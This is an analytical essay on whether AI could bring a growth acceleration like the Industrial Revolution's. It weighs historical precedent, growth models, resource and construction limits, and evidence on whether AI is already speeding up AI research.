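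Crafts stressed that invention and adoption may have different causes, and the countries that industrialized after Britain are better evidence about adoption than about invention. Switzerland built a successful cotton industry on water power, with hardly any coal, so a country could copy at least this part of the Industrial Revolution without the resource Allen and Pomeranz consider essential to starting it. The French departments that Kelly and his colleagues studied are also evidence about adoption, because by the 1820s French manufacturers had been using British methods for decades.

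France's slower growth after 1789 does not show that it would have industrialised later than Britain under equal conditions. It spent much of the next 26 years at war, and by the time peace came British firms had a long lead in cotton and iron. French manufacturers sensibly concentrated on other things, such as silk and fine goods. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, but once Britain had industrialised, other countries could copy it, so we can't tell whether any of them would have industrialised on their own.

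## How far one past acceleration raises the odds of another

Even without a second independent case, Britain proves that lasting, faster growth is possible. Anyone who argues that an economy can never grow much faster than it has so far needs to explain why the same argument would have been wrong in 1800.

The Industrial Revolution is less informative about how often such changes happen. The chance of exactly one acceleration since 1700 is 37% if they come once in 300 years on average, and 3% if they come once in 10,000 years. If the period had been chosen at random, this would favour the higher rate by about twelve to one. But people look at this period because it contains the Industrial Revolution, and that selection removes most of the evidence for the higher rate.

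One past acceleration also gives almost no idea how large the next would be, because a single case cannot show how much such events vary. Even the size of this one depends on the measure. Growth of British total output rose about tenfold from its average before 1700, but growth of output per head rose only about fourfold.

### The argument from failed foresight

Adam Smith and David Ricardo, both quoted in Wrigley's VoxEU column, wrote while Britain was industrialising and expected the shortage of land to end growth. Smith thought that once a country had gained all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed, wages and profits would probably both be very low. Ricardo added that this state would be "rendered permanent by the laws of nature". By Wrigley's account, economists did not see until Marx's generation that rapid growth was likely to continue.

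People who expect AI to transform growth conclude that disbelief among economists today is weak evidence against it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how far this conclusion goes:

odds after = odds before × (chance of disbelief if a change is coming / chance of disbelief if none is coming)

Suppose economists would disbelieve 90% of the time before a real acceleration and 99% of the time when none was coming (both figures are invented). Their disbelief would then lower the estimated chance of an acceleration from 10% to about 9%, so it would be weak evidence against one and no evidence for one. Experts have also been right to dismiss many predicted revolutions, which are left out of lists of their famous mistakes.

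Smith and Ricardo had reason to expect industrial growth to end. *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's work, reports his view that earlier industrial advances had ended much as they described. Their mistake was to overlook coal, so it is more useful to ask what limit today's sceptics rely on, and whether anything is loosening it, than to point out that economists have been wrong before.

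Economists also disagree about AI. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time, as IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'* reported. Charles Jones, whose growth model appeared earlier, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). If the mistakes of Smith and Ricardo make economists' doubts weak evidence, the same applies to their warnings.

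### Ordinary swings in growth

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, has a different objection to the precedent. He had earlier doubted, in a debate with Besiroglu about AI and growth (*The Great Inflection?*), that growth models hold far outside historical experience. In July 2026 he argued that years in which output grew at ten times its average rate were common before industrialisation but are rare now, so a tenfold rise was a smaller departure from normal than it would be today. Clancy therefore measured the acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth, which show how much growth varies from year to year. By that measure, an acceleration equal to the Industrial Revolution's would raise growth in the most advanced economies to only about 2.8% a year.

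Some illustrative round figures show why the result is so low. Suppose pre-industrial growth averaged 0.2% a year, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Growth would then exceed 2%, ten times the average, in about 36% of years. A lasting rise from 0.2% to 2% is 1.8 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. If growth now averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a rise of 0.36 standard deviations would add only 0.7 points, bringing average growth to 2.7%. A single year of 20% growth, again ten times the average, would be nine standard deviations above the average.

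However, the early swings mostly cancelled out. Harvests probably caused most of them, since farming was the largest industry, though wars and epidemics also contributed. If a bad harvest cuts output by 5% and the next one is normal, output grows by 5.3% in the second year. That is more than 25 times the average growth rate, but the country is no richer than it was two years earlier.

A lasting rise should be compared with swings in long averages, which are much smaller. If each year's growth is independent of the last, average growth over 50 years has a standard deviation of

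5 / √50 ≈ 0.7 points.

If output recovers fully from each shock the following year, as it roughly does after a bad harvest, the figure is only

5 / 50 = 0.1 points.

The rise of 1.8 points is therefore between 2.5 and 18 standard deviations, not 0.36. Clancy's 2.8% greatly understates how unusual the change was.

He is right, though, that the tenfold ratio is a poor guide, because when average growth is so close to zero, even a small improvement is a large multiple. The Bank of England's *How has growth changed over time?* puts growth in world output per person at only 0.01% a year for nearly 3,000 years before 1750. Even at ten times that rate, 0.1% a year, living standards would take about 700 years to double.

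Earlier bursts of growth are a better comparison than single years. Holland once grew as fast as early industrial Britain, whose growth stood out mainly because it lasted. Mokyr (2018) makes the same contrast, calling earlier growth "slow, intermittent, and reversible".

No comparable burst of growth has reached 20 or 30% a year. *Techno-economics (1)* reports Robert Gordon's finding that output per head in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year since 1300. Countries that grew faster were catching up with a richer one. The Industrial Revolution is a good precedent for sustaining a known growth rate, but a weaker one for reaching a rate far above any yet seen.

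### The odds under different clocks

The simplest way to estimate the odds is to count past accelerations. *A note on historical economic growth* dates the one that came with farming to about 10,000 years ago and the one that came with industry to about 200. If *k* accelerations happened in *n* past periods, and the odds have not changed, the chance of at least one in the next *m* periods is

1 − (1 − *k*/*n*)^*m*.

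Two accelerations in 100 centuries give a 2% chance for the coming century. But we can also count periods in doublings of world output instead of centuries. By Hanson's figures, output doubled between seven and eight times because of farming and has doubled a little over nine times because of industry, for a total of about 17 doublings. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a century contains 4.3 doublings.

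| Periods counted | Accelerations counted | Chance of another in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 centuries | Farming and industry | 2% |
| 100 centuries | Industry only | 1% |
| 17 doublings of output | Farming and industry | 42% |
| 17 doublings of output | Industry only | 23% |

Leaving out farming is arguably fairer, because the count starts there and so was certain to include it. Two events are also so few that, even if calendar time is the right measure, they are compatible with anywhere from a 0.2% to a 7% chance of an acceleration per century.

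The case for counting doublings of output instead of years is that a larger economy has more inventors and more money for research, so more can happen in a year. *Eureka all day long* (2025) puts world growth at 0.1% a year over the first seventeen centuries AD and 2.8% in the twentieth. At those rates, output doubled about four times in the twentieth century and about two and a half times in the first seventeen combined, yet a calendar count gives every century the same weight.

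Kremer's loop is a problem for this count because, if growth speeds up a little with every doubling, farming and industry are parts of one continuous process, not separate events. The result also depends on what qualifies as an acceleration. Counting Philippon's American break of about 1930 as a third would raise the 42% to 57%. If nothing since the Industrial Revolution qualifies, the economy has doubled about nine times without another acceleration. At these odds, that would happen about a third of the time, so it is not strong evidence against them.

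*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) starts from two records that point in different directions. Output per head in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, while the growth rate of world output has risen greatly over 10,000 years. Davidson used growth theory to explain both, then made two judgements about AI, which Open Philanthropy summarises. He gave a more than 30% chance that human-level AI will arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and a more than one in three chance that explosive growth will follow if it does. Multiplying these gives at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. He also gave at least a 25% chance that the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years by then.

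### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. For AI, this could be general-purpose technologies or all the inventions that people once expected to change the world. Of the general-purpose technologies steam, electricity and computers, only steam was part of a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution, which suggests odds of about one in three. That estimate is generous, because steam contributed little to British growth and the list suffers from selection bias. Among all inventions expected to change the world, the share must be far lower, perhaps one in 200, though nobody has counted.

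The starting probability determines how strong the evidence for an acceleration must be. To raise a one-in-three chance to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is twice as likely to appear if AI will cause an acceleration as if it will not. If the starting chance is one in 200, the evidence must be 199 times as likely. Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they class AI as a general-purpose technology because it is spreading through every industry, their starting probability already reflects that spread, and they cannot use it again to raise the odds.

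In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accept that a typical new technology starts with low odds of causing explosive growth. Fusion reactors, for example, could be cheap and valuable without causing it. They make an exception for AI that can match people at most or all economic tasks, because they think the evidence about such AI is strong enough to outweigh the record of other technologies. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who would apply the low odds to such AI, though it leaves open whether anyone will build it.

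The choice of class matters just as much when forecasters estimate that. In a separate report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated when researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He treated each year as a trial that might succeed and set the chance for the first year, 1/*X*, by looking at several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and another was developments that transformed work and society. He chose the other settings so that the chance of success within the first *X* years was about 50%. A rule with this property gives the chance of success in the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, as

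*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

AI has been a field of research since 1956, so suppose there have been 70 years of failure. The chance of AGI by 2100 is then 30% if *X* is 100 and 6% if *X* is 1,000. These values are only illustrations, but they show how strongly the result depends on a number that nobody can measure. *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* explains the method, which one reader of the paper called useless because no clear event counts as the first trial. That goes too far, since the method at least makes the assumptions visible, but any count of accelerations has the same problem.

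Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, advises against relying on one favourite episode. Many commentators compare AI with electricity, whose benefits took decades to arrive. He would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by radical new technologies, and to the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly soon. Growth can therefore speed up without a revolutionary technology, and when such a technology does speed it up, the effect can last only about a decade.

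### When a likeness supports a prediction

Philosophers of science have studied when it is reasonable to argue from one case to another. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse separated the similarities between two cases from the causal connections within each. A similarity supports a prediction only if the shared features helped cause the outcome in the known case and the new case lacks nothing essential to that cause. Paul Bartha's related test, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), is to state how the features and the outcome were connected in the known case, then check whether anything would prevent the same connection in the new one.

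Many popular comparisons between AI and steam do not show that AI will accelerate growth as the Industrial Revolution did. Electricity also attracted heavy investment, had uses in many industries and replaced human work, but it did not cause a comparable acceleration.

*Explosive growth from substitution* identifies a mechanism that may link the Industrial Revolution to future growth from AI. It attributes the growth of the Industrial Revolution to technology that let producers substitute other inputs for land, and argues that this could have produced the observed take-off even without other gains in productivity. AI would work in the same way if it let producers substitute machines for human labour on a similar scale. Current data provide little evidence of how close this is. The largest unknown is how much human labour it takes to make and run AI, because machines that need many workers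 do not remove the need for workers. The argument is also no more certain than its account of land, which is only one of the rival explanations of the Industrial Revolution.

Bartha's test also requires looking for differences that would break the connection. Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests one. It argues that AI must create many jobs to raise growth, because workers' incomes pay for consumption. Coal could replace land without removing customers, because land does not buy anything. This difference matters a great deal for who benefits, but it is less clear that it would stop output from growing, because the owners of the machines could spend or invest the income, and governments could tax and redistribute it.

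### The Industrial Revolution as a unit of measure

Some people use the Industrial Revolution more as a measure of how large another acceleration would be than as evidence that one is likely. Demis Hassabis has described AGI as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He meant the change would take a decade instead of a century. He made the same comparison in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced in June.

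"10 times" can mean very different things for the economy. Broadberry's growth rates imply that British output per head rose by about 80% between the 1750s and the 1850s. The table shows how much growth three readings of the phrase would mean over a single decade.

| Reading | Output per head after ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same change, ten times as fast | 1.8 times as large | 6% |
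| Ten times the percentage gain | 9 times as large | 25% |
| Ten such changes, one after another | about 360 times as large | 80% |

Taken literally, "ten industrial revolutions" means the last of these, which nobody should read as a serious forecast. Even the 6% is more than double the highest rate Gordon found. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reported in October 2026 that US growth reaches 15% a year in an extreme scenario published by the AI company Anthropic, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work and repeatedly improves itself. Anthropic does not present this scenario as a prediction. It also has a modest scenario, in which AI's effect is comparable to the internet's and US output in 2030 is only 1.6% higher than it would be without AI.

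Output may also be the wrong measure of what Hassabis means. He often talks about science and medicine, and a cure can be worth far more to patients than its sales add to national output. But if "10 times" refers to a broader kind of impact, it has no agreed unit, so nobody could check whether the prediction came true.

Present growth is not a fair test of Hassabis's claim either, because he is talking about what would follow AGI. Haver Analytics compares the slogan with US growth of 1.75% a year in the first half of 2026, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) found no decisive evidence of a transformation in its 12 indicators as of July. Hassabis thinks AGI has a very good chance of arriving within five years but still requires several major advances, and he has called AI a bit overhyped in the short term.

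A climate study, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026), makes the same comparison more precisely. It adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. AI can raise growth in the model by making productivity rise faster or by automating more tasks, which increases the share of income that goes to capital. Without AI, output per head grows by 1.8% a year in 2100. The rate is about 2.1% with AI that resembles earlier information technology and 4.1% with AI that resembles the Industrial Revolution.

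Ye and colleagues describe 4.1% growth as consistent with historical industrial revolutions. They assume this figure in their model, so their results are not evidence that AI will have this effect. They call such growth "explosive", though it is only 2.3 times the rate without AI and forecasters usually reserve the word for about 30% a year. Other ways of applying the British acceleration to the present give very different rates.

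| Method | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Add the British rise in growth per head, 0.56 points | 2.4% |
| Add the same number of standard deviations (Clancy) | 2.8% |
| Ye and colleagues' assumption | 4.1% |
| Multiply growth per head by about four, as in Britain | 7% |
| Multiply growth of total world output by ten | 30% |

The British record cannot show which method is right. Adding percentage points makes sense if AI would be a new source of growth alongside the existing ones. Multiplying makes sense if AI would speed up all the existing sources, as it might if it did most scientific research.

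In the climate model, with weak climate policy, AI that resembles information technology adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100, while AI that resembles the Industrial Revolution adds 0.8°C. The estimated damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide in 2100 rises from $376 to $4,107. A government that used the higher figure to set climate policy would be relying on both climate science and a judgement about how to translate British growth into modern terms.

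## Whether AI could remove a bottleneck as coal did

Coal eased Britain's shortage of land, and AI might ease a shortage of labour in the same way. Like land before 1760, labour now has the largest weight in production, and nobody can increase its supply quickly. If machines could do the work instead, output could grow as fast as people built machines.

### Labour in the place of land

The larger an input's weight, the less output grows when only the other inputs increase. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives labour a weight of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for everything else. Doubling the stock of machines and computers but not the workforce then multiplies output by 2^0.3, an increase of 23%. If labour's weight is 0.35, the same doubling raises output by 57%, and if it is 0.1, by 87%.

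Better techniques add to these gains. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from American data that every 1% of growth in research effort eventually adds about 0.32% to productivity. Growth then feeds on itself if the inputs that people can buy more of have a combined weight above

1 − 0.32 = 0.68

which is close to the 0.75 that Roodman's equations imply. Labour's weight would have to fall below 0.32, less than half its present level. In England, land's weight took about a century to fall by nearly half.

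England also shows that growth may change little at first when an economy crosses this line. By 1860 labour and capital together had a weight of about 0.71, and the population was still growing with the economy. On this rough arithmetic, which applies a modern American estimate to Victorian Britain, growth should have been speeding up without limit. Output actually grew by about 2% a year, because people take a generation to raise. AI may not face the same delay, because a company can copy a computer program in minutes.

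The argument that substituting for land drove the Industrial Revolution applies to AI only if AI services become most of the economy and their supply chain, from chip design to building power stations, needs little labour. The table uses invented figures to show why both conditions matter.

| AI's part of the economy | Labour's share of income in AI's supply chain | Labour's share elsewhere | Labour's share overall |
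|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 64% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| 80% | 10% | 70% | 22% |

Only the last economy falls below 32%. Coal easily met the second condition because a mine takes up little land. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI, but researchers could do so today, one industry at a time, without guessing what future systems could do.

Labour's share of income has barely fallen in the 2020s, as people who draw the parallel concede. This is weak evidence against the parallel, because AI is still a small part of the economy, and the first row of the table shows that even a supply chain with few workers would hardly change the total. A stronger objection is that labour has far more uses than farmland had. As people get richer, they may also spend more on work that machines cannot do, perhaps in health care, which would keep labour's share up.

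### How copied workers could speed up growth

The case for explosive growth starts with the fact that AI systems can be copied. Training one is expensive, but once a company has a system that can do a job, it can run as many copies as its chips and electricity allow. Selling what the copies produce pays for more chips. If some of the copies do research, more output again leads to more ideas, restoring the loop that falling birth rates broke.

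Erdil and Besiroglu first leave research out. They calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for output to grow by 30% a year with no new inventions at all. Using American figures for capital and the workforce, they find

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. If it invests a fifth, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that computers able to match this cost about $15,000, so the condition holds, but only just.

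The result is sensitive to every number in the calculation. Some estimates put the brain at 10^16 operations a second, which raises the cost to $150,000, and the economy would then have to invest everything it produced. At the cited rate, with computing prices halving every 2.5 years, the cost would fall to the limit in a little over eight years. The calculation also assumes software as efficient as a brain and leaves out the cost of a body. Industrial robots cost about $100,000 each, nearly seven times the limit, so the argument holds for manual work only if robots become much cheaper.

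Research could make growth faster still. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how much more research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. In the long run, their model has

growth of productivity = 0.75 × growth of research effort ÷ 2.4

The 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and the 2.4 accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. When research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its actual rate, productivity grows by 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times faster immediately, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 22. To hold that pace for ten years while ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, a further 29-fold increase that brings the total to about 620-fold.

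MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than this. They estimate that AI's total capacity for mental work was growing about 25-fold a year in early 2025. In their cautious scenario, it grows only fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, and research effort still increases about ten-million-fold in a decade. But much research depends on experiments that must be done one after another. In a variant that allows for this, the same increase in research effort raises productivity growth to about 20% a year, not far above the 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade. That 20% doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find. They accept that the case is no longer clear once this is included, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

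New ideas do not produce goods by themselves, so the next step is robots that build factories that make more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse give one to three years as the usual time to build a power plant or high-tech factory. In their example, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of the factories are building new ones at any time. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or 32% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth. If only half were building new ones, the rate would be 22%. Either rate applies at first only to the automated factories, and the growth rate of the whole economy approaches it as those factories become a larger share of the total.

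They also estimate that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself within six months by working five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year. The first robots might do so if they were as capable as people, but the hundred-millionth would not, because each new robot lowers the price of the work it does. In the same way, a French spinner's profit from the jenny would have shrunk once her neighbours bought their own.

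### Weak links

Economists who expect slower growth start from the tasks that AI cannot do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage in a long process of automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports their finding that machines could in principle send growth to infinity, but that the parts of the economy that are hard to improve limit it.

How much these parts matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below one, every task is essential. At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula is simple:

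output = 1 / (*s* / *x* + 1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of tasks, by value, that AI takes over, *x* is how many times as many of them the economy can now do, and output starts at 1. If *x* becomes unlimited, *s*/*x* falls to zero and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*). Unlimited output in tasks with a 20% share therefore raises total output by at most 25%. With a 90% share, total output rises tenfold. Software is about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

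*From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times, makes a similar argument. It says AI might double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, but that this would raise output by only 20%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be smaller still, at 11%.

These figures don't account for workers changing tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the tasks that remain. If AI does 90% of tasks, the remaining 10% can have ten times as many workers, which raises output by another factor of ten.

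| Share of tasks with unlimited output | Output if workers stay in their old tasks | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A hundredfold rise averages at least 30% a year if it takes less than about 18 years. But an accountant cannot become a nurse overnight, so the last column is an upper limit. The elasticity is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu borrow a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from estimates for capital and labour in the United States, which may not apply to tasks. If the elasticity is a third and people keep a quarter of the tasks, output rises only eightfold, or about 7% a year over thirty years, even if every worker can change jobs. People might keep that many tasks simply because firms do not trust AI to work unsupervised.

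Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how such weak links have affected American growth. In their model, a firm automates a task when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The firm gains afterwards, because machines improve at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. The model implies that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, their productivity would have grown 87% less since then. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

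When they project the model forward, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry. They warn in the draft that the numbers may change. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable only after 2100, though these figures may belong to a different scenario. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

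Estimates for the next ten years are lower and vary widely. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. At its peak, steam added 0.41 points a year to growth in output per worker.

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model includes little that is specific to AI. It has no digital workers whose number grows with investment, and its inventors improve all tasks alike instead of focusing on the scarce ones. The history of British cotton supports his point about inventors, because they developed the power loom after machine spinning had made weaving the bottleneck. But the loom spread slowly, so strong incentives do not guarantee a quick solution. His point about digital workers is less convincing, because the two sides disagree about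 whether AI can do the remaining tasks.

The weak-links formula can also produce an explosion, but it comes later. Suppose AI takes over another 1% of all tasks each year and workers don't move to other tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by 1% in the first year and by 2% a year once half the tasks are automated. Growth reaches 11% when 90% are automated and 33% at 96%. Automating the last tasks raises output the most because they limit how much the rest can contribute. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

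Weak links are a bigger problem for the claim about a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give mental work a weight of 0.7 in research, and physical work and equipment 0.3, in a formula where enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5 instead, unlimited thinking with the same laboratories raises research effort by a factor of only 1/0.3, or 3.3, while their claim requires a factor of 620. Progress would be about two and a half times as fast. As they argue, researchers with unlimited help would choose better experiments and run more simulations, but these improvements would have to make up for a very large gap.

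### Energy, copper and construction

Coal removed one limit on growth, but others then constrained it. Similarly, an economy that no longer depended on human labour would still need energy, materials and time to build.

Energy would limit growth only after a large expansion. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put it at nearer ten thousand times. On either estimate, energy use could grow a hundredfold. If output and energy use both grew at 30% a year, that would take almost 18 years, so the limited supply of sunlight would eventually end explosive growth but would not stop it from starting.

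Copper is scarcer. Enough solar panels to raise energy use a hundredfold would contain about 20 billion tons of it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world's reserves and resources, including undiscovered ones, at 6.6 billion tons. They suggest that miners could turn to poorer rock or engineers could find substitutes. Substitutes look more promising, because the Earth's crust is only about 0.006% copper, and getting a ton of copper from ordinary rock would mean digging up at least 17,000 tons of rock.

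The speed of construction limits growth more tightly than any of these ceilings. China has had the fastest sustained growth of any large economy, at about 10% a year, with peaks of about 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think growth could reach twice that peak if AI also helps to build factories. That is possible, but China grew partly by copying equipment that other countries had already designed and by moving hundreds of millions of people out of farming, and neither would help an economy that has to develop its robots first.

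Local opposition can also slow construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with the $2.4 trillion that The Korea Times gives for spending on AI infrastructure. Money may run short sooner, because AI companies have increased the computing power used to train leading models four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and no customer's income grows that fast.

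Erdil and Besiroglu considered these limits, regulation, and several other objections. They judged each of the main objections unlikely to stop explosive growth by itself, and gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies can use their systems on their own research without waiting for robots, power stations or the rest of the economy. If the resulting feedback is strong enough, AI could improve faster and faster, and it might remove the remaining bottlenecks sooner than past automation suggests.

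Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong it has to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no increase in human researchers or computing power. This happens when

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the return to research, *b* is the effect of better AI on research effort, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI. They set *a* at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while the people and computers devoted to research have also about tripled. They put *c* at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI systems. The remaining term, *b*, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

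For the actual figure they rely on Anthropic, whose staff said in a survey that Claude, the company's AI system, made them about four times as productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point, which is too little. To reach 15% a point, Claude would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive.

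Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which supports the view that the feedback is still too weak. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and the threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make *a* about 2.1 and lower the threshold to between 7 and 8%, so Anthropic's figure, taken at face value, would exceed it. Other estimates put the improvement below threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

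Two of the nine economists work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. In a research note for METR (2026), they called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also asked AI companies to publish more data. The companies have not disclosed, for example, how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI systems.

The pace of progress does not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1 if researchers are productive for other reasons. The number can also rise above 1 some time before anyone sees progress speed up.

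Most of the evidence that AI is helping comes from the companies that sell it:

- Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. By its count, as Cunningham and colleagues report, engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
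- In the same account, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.
- OpenAI's median researcher spent almost nothing on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes.

Lines of code and spending measure how much people use AI, but they don't measure what people discover with it. The figures on coding and releases showed that, in software generally, a large rise in code led to a much smaller rise in finished products.

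An outside test gave a less impressive result. METR chose a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The programmers had already made training 33 times faster, and each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised entry. The Decoder reported that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because the easy gains had already been made, but researchers at leading companies also work on systems that others have already improved.

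The weak-links formula helps explain why Anthropic's 26% need not mean much faster progress. Suppose Claude did 26% of research tasks at unlimited speed. At an elasticity of 0.5, total research would rise by 35%, or by 83% if the researchers who had done those tasks moved to the others. Both figures are less than a doubling, and Claude still needs supervision. Nobody knows the real elasticity for AI research.

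The overall pace has not doubled. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. AI may still have contributed, because progress might have slowed without it.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and writing efficient code. Progress on these tasks could keep accelerating itself without making AI much better at nursing, building or running a firm. Similarly, British spinning improved by 6% a year for half a century while output per head across the whole economy grew by about half a per cent a year.

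### How closely AI resembles coal

| Feature | Coal and land | AI and labour | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scarce input with a large weight | Land, 0.54 before 1760 | Labour, about 0.7 | Yes |
| A substitute that can grow much faster | Coal use grew twelvefold in a century | AI computing power grows about threefold a year | Yes, and AI is far faster |
| Use of the substitute helps to produce more of it | Steam engines drained coal mines | AI writes code for new AI systems | Yes, but the strength for AI is uncertain |
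| Range of uses to replace | Mainly fuel and fodder | Nearly every kind of work | No |
| Fall in the scarce input's share of income | Rents fell by about two-thirds relative to wages between 1760 and 1860 | Labour's share has barely fallen | Not so far |
| Little of the scarce input needed to supply the substitute | Mines took up little land | Nobody has measured labour in AI's whole supply chain | Unknown |
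| Tasks the substitute cannot do | People still needed land for food and cotton | Possibly supervision, care and physical experiments | Unknown |
| Growth once the limit eased | About 2% a year | Estimates run from 2.5% to over 30% | Unknown |
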